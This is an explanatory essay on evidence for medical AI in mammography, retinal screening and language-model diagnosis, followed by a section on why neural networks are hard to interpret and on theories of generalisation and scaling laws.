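Good results on stored images do not guarantee that a program will work in a clinic. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied the company's retina program in 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes. They had sometimes waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's opinion, while the program could answer in minutes. But it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken for the photographs. Nurses had to send patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, even when the eye looked healthy to them. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

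The earlier test had excluded images of this kind, so its sensitivity of 97.5% didn't apply to them. The problem was partly fixable. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The program's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and their specificities were almost identical.

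In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography program at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that its threshold for flagging women was out of date. They had chosen the threshold using mammograms from about 2016. In the first weeks, the program flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. A stricter threshold lowered the program's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was still 0.98, so it could rank women by risk as well as before.

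Some programs already make decisions without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 900-person trial of one that detects diabetic retinopathy. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the targets the researchers had agreed with the US regulator. Those targets were a minimum standard, which the program could meet without outperforming an ophthalmologist.

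### The MASAI trial

Even a program that reads images more accurately than a doctor may not improve care, since doctors may ignore its warnings or trust it too much. A randomised trial can test whether it does. The first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

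In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. These radiologists could also see the areas the program had marked as suspicious.

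The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Either the screening missed them or they grew quickly afterwards. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With the program | Two radiologists, no program |
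|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the program group also did 44% fewer readings.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the program, but the trial did not establish that the program reduces them. About 82 women had interval cancers with the program and about 93 without it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

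The researchers had designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests the more modest claim that reading with the program is at least not much worse. They decided beforehand to accept the new method if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, and the program narrowly passed. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

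The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. With the program, that is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

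Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would have harmed them. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they never would, so treating them does only harm. This problem is called overdiagnosis. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can also grow slowly. As Sánchez points out, MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

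MASAI also did not compare a network with a doctor, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this program can do the work of two for most women, with no large loss of safety. Hospitals can use that result without knowing whether the program or the radiologist reads mammograms better.

### PRAIM and other studies of screening

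The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a program made by Vara, which employed some of the researchers. The program labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal". Its "safety net" warned radiologists when they were about to clear a mammogram that the program had rated highly suspicious.

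With the program, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for more tests. These figures depend on a statistical correction, before which the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The correction was needed because some radiologists used the program's viewer for the mammograms labelled "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, which shifted cancers into the group without the program. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and the result held up, but random assignment would have made the correction unnecessary.

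The safety net is the clearest sign that the program helped. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of its warnings, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the program had labelled "normal". The program and the radiologists made different mistakes, which is why the combination can beat either one. Screening with the program found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry here than in MASAI.

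ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women published in 2023, came closer to testing a program on its own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study from 2026, describes how two radiologists and a program read every mammogram independently, and a group of radiologists discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. The two radiologists' flags led to 250 cancer diagnoses, those of one radiologist plus the program to 261, and the program's own to 246. The program was about as good as two radiologists at the initial reading, but radiologists still decided whom to call back.

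### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists and AI to read most images together.

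As a forecast about accuracy, this was premature but not absurd. Ten years later, the best mammography programs equal or beat a single reader in some large studies, and the Thai retina program had higher sensitivity than specialists. Nothing comparable exists for the full range of scans a radiologist reads.

The forecast was wrong about jobs. The Mayo Clinic in the United States had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. According to the magazine Works in Progress, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Demand for scans has grown, most programs look for only one or a few conditions, and radiologists also perform biopsies and advise other doctors. In the MASAI trial, the program reduced the number of readings by 44%, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

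## Have language models surpassed doctors at diagnosing written cases?

The programs that read mammograms and retinal images look for one disease or a few, but a patient with a fever could have any of hundreds. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis for almost any case described in words.

Most language models had no special training in diagnosis. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. It gives every possible next word a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose a training text reads "bleeding gums and slow healing suggest a lack of vitamin C", and the network gives "C" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Predicting many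 such words well requires weights that capture which symptoms go with which diseases. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and, in models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), to write out intermediate steps first.

### A yardstick from 1959

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in *Science* testing diagnostic computers on difficult written cases. Researchers have usually taken these cases from the case conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that an expert receives a patient's history and early test results, lists the possible diseases, called a differential diagnosis, and then chooses a final answer. Laboratory evidence, usually from tissue, establishes the correct diagnosis.

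These cases therefore have better reference answers than a panel's majority vote. But the journal chooses them because they are hard and instructive. All the patients are ill, so the cases can't show how often a program would diagnose disease in healthy people. The cases are also published, so a model's training data may have included them.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of the conferences to o1-preview, an early version of o1. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. It scored 79.8% on cases published before the end of its training data and 73.5% on later ones. That difference is small enough to be chance, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result.

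### Six experiments with o1

The conferences were the first of six experiments. In three others, o1-preview answered cases that doctors had already worked through, mostly for earlier studies. The doctors in the last two rows of the table could use their normal reference sources but no language model.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up the reasoning in a teaching case | 20 | perfect score in 78 of 80 responses | perfect score in 28 of 80 |
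| Choose the next steps in a patient's care | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnose cases that nobody has published | 6 | 97% | 74% |

The first row measures how well a write-up presents its reasoning, not whether a model's written reasons match its computation. The model could not have memorised the answers in the last row, but with only six cases, its lead of about 20 points was not statistically significant. The o1-preview model also did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Brodeur and colleagues' summary that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments is therefore slightly too strong.

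In the fifth experiment, 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. Their estimates varied much more widely than the model's.

The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The full version of o1 and two attending physicians (senior, fully trained doctors) each listed up to five diagnoses at three stages. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked, since when asked who had written each list, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

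| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, the first assessment on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the two doctors diagnosed 42 and 38. This is better evidence than the puzzles because hospital staff wrote the records during ordinary work and nobody edited them afterwards. But the comparison included only two doctors, who specialised in internal medicine rather than emergency care and never saw the patients. Triage staff also mainly need to decide who is in danger, which doesn't always require a diagnosis.

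Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that models are good at combining information a doctor has already gathered. They are much worse at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient or hearing hesitation in a voice.

### Microsoft's simulated panel

Gathering information includes deciding what to ask and which tests are worth their cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this that Microsoft built, which turns 304 of the journal's case conferences into a game. The player, either a doctor or a program, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a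 test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. A second model, the judge, compares the player's final diagnosis with the published one, and software adds up the price of the tests.

Microsoft's own system is MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. It is a set of instructions, with no weights of its own, that makes an ordinary language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. Another picks the tests that would best distinguish them, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. After each debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

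One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel's instructions, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

*Science* published the main results in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the 304 hard cases, and generalist doctors solved 36.1%. On the records of 325 emergency patients, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%.

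The doctors worked alone but could consult reference works. In the 2025 version of the study, Nori and colleagues had barred 21 doctors from all outside sources so they could not look up the published cases. Those doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case and solved 19.9%. Specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and neither took part, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. MAI-DxO clearly beat generalists working alone, but that doesn't make it superhuman in the strict sense. Nori and colleagues ask whether a hospital's whole team would be the right comparison.

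The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they are still a selected group. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they come from patients admitted to a hospital who had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis on file. Clinicians checked the diagnoses in 71 of the records and corrected 13, so some of the unchecked diagnoses are probably wrong too.

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from its underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases. The panel added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 from $8,400 a case. The panel helped the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. Inc. Russia reports that the panel raised the newer GPT-5.5's accuracy on hard cases from 72% to almost 87%, but that the model scored about 85% on emergency cases with or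 without the panel.

The panel matters more for cost. Microsoft estimates that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests. Language models without such instructions tend to order too many tests. In the 2025 study, o3 alone spent $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports a similar result from 200 cases, where the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors'.

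### When people use the model

Access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' scores in a 2024 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, even though the model alone outscored them. The study tested GPT-4 and 50 generalist doctors on the same six unpublished cases that o1-preview later answered. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for doctors who could use it and 74% for doctors with only their usual sources. Doctors with access to the model would have scored 16 points higher by copying its answers.

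That study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and doctors have had more practice with chatbots. A second study by Goh's group, published in 2025, gave a different result. On decisions about patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (42%) and better than doctors without it (34%).

People without medical training face a harder task, since they have to decide which of their symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to work out what might be wrong in written medical scenarios and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot or any other source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition far more often than the people using them did. Those people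 did no better than the group without a chatbot. Some left out important details, and others failed to pick the right condition from the model's suggestions, problems that can't arise when a test gives the model the whole case.

### Results from real clinics

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questions patients itself, in a text chat. Google built it on its general Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. In earlier simulations with actors as patients, AMIE matched or beat primary care doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and a doctor watched every conversation and could stop it.

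Supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they corrected or clarified a few points. For the 98 patients in the analysis, three doctors used the medical record to determine a final diagnosis eight weeks after the appointment. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75% and among the first seven in 90%.

No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it rested on the judgement of a doctor who might have seen AMIE's list beforehand. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that doctors answered a survey after 60 of the appointments and had read AMIE's report before 44 of those. Some of the agreement between AMIE and the final diagnosis may therefore come from AMIE's influence on the doctor.

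Other doctors, who did not know the source, rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors. They found AMIE's plans for tests and treatment less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE was at a disadvantage here because it could not examine patients or see their full medical records. The study had no control group, so it could not show whether AMIE improved care. It also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

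A randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), did measure what happened to patients. It took place in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a program called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checks an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

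The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that did not go away. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is misleading without the raw rates. The adjustment is reasonable, because the balance between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

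Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. This agrees with *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in Penda's clinics that found fewer errors with a similar tool. However, reviewers who work from notes may give higher ratings partly because the notes are better. The trial found no difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly, and officers with AI Consult identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes.

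Officers also ignored much of the program's advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716.

Language models have outscored generalist doctors on written records and in simulations, but neither clinic study showed that patients recovered better. Better recovery will be hard to show where serious outcomes are rare. Bilal Mateen, who worked on the Kenyan trial, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at a Boston hospital, who will receive their usual care while researchers compare the program's recommendations with their doctors' decisions. That study can measure the program's accuracy on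 real patients, but not whether following its advice would make them healthier.

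## Why can the designers of a network not explain what it has learned?

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. The network learned from camera images of the road, with Pomerleau's own steering as the correct response. He would drive for a few minutes while it trained, then let it take over. As he recalls in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), this went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved. He grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash.

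The network had only four or five hidden units and at most about 5,000 weights, and Pomerleau had programmed it himself. He still found the fault only by showing the network many different images and recording its responses. The network had been using the grass along the roadside to judge the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass.

### Training rewards only the right answer

Nothing in the training had discouraged the network from following the grass. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss, and the loss depends only on the outputs. Suppose a much simpler program steers by two measurements of how sharply the road bends, r from the edges of the road and g from the edges of the grass:

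steering = w₁r + w₂g

On every training road the grass runs alongside the road, so r and g are equal. The right answer is r, so the program is correct whenever the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights start at the arbitrary values −0.2 and 0.6. Because the inputs are equal, the slopes are equal too, and every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training ends at 0.1 and 0.9 with no error.

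This program relies nine times as heavily on the grass as on the road. On a curving bridge, where g falls to 0, it turns the wheel only a tenth as far as it should. Had the weights started at 0.6 and −0.2, training would have ended at 0.9 and 0.1, and the program would have crossed the bridge almost correctly. Both programs have zero loss on the training roads, so more practice on those roads would change neither.

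### Knowledge spread over many units

Anyone can see what is wrong with the two-weight program, because each weight belongs to a named measurement. Pomerleau's network received only the brightness of points in a picture and had to form its own measurements from them. Networks store what they learn this way across many connections. In Scientific American, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compared this to how the brain stores a phone number, with no particular place holding the first digit.

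Researchers call this a distributed representation. Each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across several units, and each unit takes part in several concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has units this way. Suppose two units have to represent three things that might appear on a road, using these activities:

bridge = (1, 0), tunnel = (−0.5, 0.87), level crossing = (−0.5, −0.87)

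Each detector in the next layer multiplies the two activities by the numbers for its own concept, adds the products, and outputs 0 if the sum is negative. When the picture shows a tunnel, the tunnel detector gets 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The other two get about −0.5 and output 0. All three detectors work, but an activity of −0.5 in the first unit could mean either a tunnel or a level crossing. If a bridge and a tunnel appear together, their detectors fall to about 0.5, so the arrangement suits concepts that rarely appear together.

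Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn to use one unit for several concepts when each concept is rare. Large networks have such units too. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. A designer who labelled it "cat" after looking at a few pictures would miss its response to cars.

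### Visible weights and hidden computation

A person could read all 308,200 weights of the small network in the Stanford lecture in three and a half days, at one a second. Reading them would explain very little, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. For example, a hidden unit may output its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a designer doubles the unit's bias and every weight leading into it, and halves every weight leading out, the network gives exactly the same answers as before. A weight of 0.8 in one network can therefore have the same effect as a weight of 1.6 in another.

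When programmers write a chess evaluation by hand, they choose each feature before giving it a number. For example, a programmer decides that an exposed king matters and then sets the penalty at −0.5. If she changes it to −0.8, she knows that the score of every position with an exposed king will drop by 0.3 and that no other score will change. She can predict this even if a computer chose the original penalty by fitting it to thousands of games. A program can therefore learn its numbers from data and still be readable. It becomes hard to read when training also creates the features that the numbers apply to.

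Deep Blue's engineers could explain any single score but could not foresee what its search would find. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) therefore goes too far, in Deep Blue's case, when it describes hand-crafted AI programs as "fully understood analytically".

Some programs do learn readable formulas. In 2009 Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt of Cornell University introduced Eureqa, which combines building blocks such as addition and sines by trial and error until a formula fits the data. It rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. Its formulas usually have about a dozen adjustable numbers. Such methods suit problems with a few well-chosen measurements and do worse with raw images.

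Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, and say people invented deep learning because this is hard. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat told Scientific American that some things cannot be put into words, which is partly why training a good doctor takes 20 years. If what a network has learned has no short description, a complete explanation of it might be nearly as long as the network.

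### What classical theory expected

Designers also could not rely on theory, instead of reading the weights, to work out what kind of solution training produces. The theory they had in 2012 did not guarantee that a large network would do well on new cases.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that statistical learning theory studies when a low error on the training examples guarantees a low error on new ones. This depends on the capacity of the whole class of models that training could choose from, which is roughly its ability to fit any set of labels. If the class can fit every set of labels, a low training error gives no such guarantee.

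In the simplest version, the class contains N models and there are n training examples. With 95% probability, no model's error rate on new cases exceeds its training error by more than

√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

A computer typically stores a weight in 32 bits, so k weights allow 2^(32k) different models, and ln N is about 22k. With 50,000 examples and 100 weights, the limit is 15 percentage points. With 1.6 million weights, it is about 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

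The formula gives no guarantee that the large network will perform well on new examples, but this does not mean the network will fail. Statisticians nevertheless concluded that in practice a model with more weights than examples would memorise the examples, including their noise. A standard textbook warned that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

### Networks that memorise and still generalise

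In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this expectation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. They trained each network once with the real labels and once with random labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. The table shows their results for networks trained without any of the usual measures against memorising.

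| Network | Weights | Training labels | Right in training | Right on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | real | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels, even though there was no pattern in them to learn. Training used the same settings as with real labels and took only slightly longer. Yet when trained on real labels, one of these networks classified 86% of new pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised over 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

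The standard bounds on the gap between training and test accuracy depend on the class of models or the training method, not on the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept both the same when they replaced the real labels with random ones. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points, so any such bound that holds for this network must be at least that large. It therefore cannot explain why the gap with real labels is only 14 points.

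The experiment showed that gradient descent can reach models that memorise noise, so it is not confined to a small, simple part of the models that the weights allow. The penalties on large weights and the random cropping of pictures that designers add don't account for most of Inception's accuracy on new pictures either, because switching both off lowered it only from 89% to 86%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that none of this contradicts the classical theorems. The theorems' guarantee requires a simple class, but a model can do well without one. The table also shows that a network's design matters. Both networks fitted the real labels perfectly, but one did much better on new pictures, and neither its training score nor its number of weights explains the difference.

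### Double descent

In the classical picture, the error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It falls while the extra weights capture real patterns and rises when they start to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models and found that the error falls again, typically below the bottom of the U, a pattern they named double descent.

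In an invented example, a program estimates the distance to a wall from the readings of up to four unreliable sensors. It multiplies each sensor's reading by that sensor's weight and adds the results. It learns the weights from two examples, at 1 and 2 metres, and then has to estimate the distance from new readings taken at 1 metre.

| Sensor | Training, 1 m | Training, 2 m | New case, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
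| A | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

| Sensors used | Weights | Training error | Estimate for the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | small | 0.91 m |
| A and B | −2.5, 3.75 | none | 1.88 m |
| All four | 0.22, 0.21, 0.31, 0.25 | none | 0.99 m |

With two weights and two examples, only one pair of weights fits exactly. These weights have to be large and opposite in sign to reproduce the sensors' errors, so they magnify any small error in a new reading. With four weights, there are infinitely many exact fits. The program could still use −2.5, 3.75, 0 and 0, but the table shows the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, 0.25 instead of 20. This fit uses all the sensors, so their errors partly cancel. Gradient descent finds it without being programmed to favor small weights, provided the model is a weighted sum like this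 one and the weights start at zero.

Belkin and colleagues saw the same pattern with 10,000 handwritten digits. They used a two-layer network whose first-layer weights were random and fixed, so it learned only the weights on the features that layer produced. Its error peaked at 10,000 features, where it could not classify new digits, and with more features fell below its earlier minimum. Fully trained networks gave a similar curve.

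Double descent does not mean that a bigger model always predicts better. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) fits polynomials to 20 points and suggests that using a very large model can remove the need to find the right size. But *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation* (2026) analyses polynomial fits in which the second descent ends at a curve that predicts worse than a flat line. When more than one curve fits the data exactly, the outcome depends on which one the method picks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that the peak in error generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early remove it.

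### Is simplicity the answer?

Belkin and colleagues think that larger models do better because they contain smoother functions that fit the training data exactly, and they compare choosing the smoothest to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this comparison relies on a classical theorem about the capacity of a whole class of models, whereas smoothness is a property of a single model. They know of no theorem that links a single model's simplicity to good generalisation. Simplicity also depends on how one describes a model. A wave sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, yet the class of such waves has infinite capacity.

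Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies in effect that older theory already covers the case. His bound replaces ln N with ln(1/P), where P is the probability the researcher assigns to a model before seeing the data. If the researcher assigns higher P to models that compress to smaller files, ln(1/P) is about 0.69 times the file's size in bits. A network trained on 50,000 pictures that compressed to 5,800 bits would have a limit of 20 percentage points, however many weights it started with. A network that had memorised 50,000 random labels could not compress below about 166,000 bits, the space needed to record the labels. Its limit would be 107 points, which is too large to guarantee anything, as it should be for random labels.

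Unlike the bounds that Zhang and colleagues ruled out, this one differs between the two networks. Wilson reports that researchers have used such bounds to obtain meaningful guarantees for networks with billions of weights. But they have to train and compress a network to find out how small it gets, so the bound does not explain why training on real photographs produces a compressible network. Wilson lists the way networks form their own features among the things that remain mysterious, and designers would need to understand that process to explain what a network has learned.

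### The 2026 case for a theory

Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging that they call learning mechanics, and in April 2026 they set out five lines of research in support of it.

| Line of research | Example | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks with exact solutions | networks without activation functions | the order in which training picks up patterns, strongest first |
| Infinitely large networks | layers with unlimited units | whether hidden units learn new features or barely change |
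| Simple empirical laws | the "edge of stability" | how sharply the loss curves during training |
| Rules for training settings | scaling the learning rate with width | a good learning rate for a large network, from tests on small ones |
| Behaviour common to many networks | image generators with different designs | near-identical pictures from the same random starting point |

The edge of stability shows how exact these predictions can be. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature S, the slope at a distance x from the lowest point is Sx, so one step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. If S is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the lowest point and lands further from it than it started. For a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. In experiments that computed each step from all the training examples, the curvature climbed to about 2/η and then stayed close to it.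 Theorists can now explain why it stops there, but not fully why it rises.

Simon and colleagues concede that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. The paper calls this "more alchemy than science", a comparison researchers had already disagreed over in 2017. Simon and colleagues also concede that no general solution exists for networks that are both deep and nonlinear, that researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature, and that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

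### Scaling laws: prediction without explanation

The best-known empirical laws in the field are neural scaling laws. As developers increase the training text, the number of weights or the computation, a language model's loss on new text falls along a smooth curve. For the amount of text P, the curve is

loss = L + A × P^(−α)

where L is the part of the loss that no amount of text removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α is 0.185, ten times as much text removes about 35% of the excess over L, and halving the excess takes about 42 times as much.

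These curves let a company forecast the result of a large training run from smaller ones. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But the curve gives only an average over all the words in the test and does not show which facts or skills account for the improvement. For most models, nobody can derive α without training a series of networks and measuring it.

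*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular explanation that scaling curves reflect similar regularities already in the data, such as the way word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used an idea of this kind to predict numerically the effect of more text.

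Their argument starts from the fact that words far apart in a text influence each other only weakly. At a distance of n words (strictly tokens, which are words or parts of words), the strength of the link falls as n^(−β). In a text of P words, chance produces false links with a strength of about 1/√P, so a network can detect real ones only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Meanwhile, the uncertainty that remains about the next word falls as n^(−γ) when the network can use n earlier words. Putting the two together gives

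α = γ / (2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so α should be 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted α is 0.141. Both predictions agree with the curves Cagnetta and colleagues measured, within the margin of error. Unlike a fitted curve, the theory behind these predictions also explains how extra text lets the network use more distant words.

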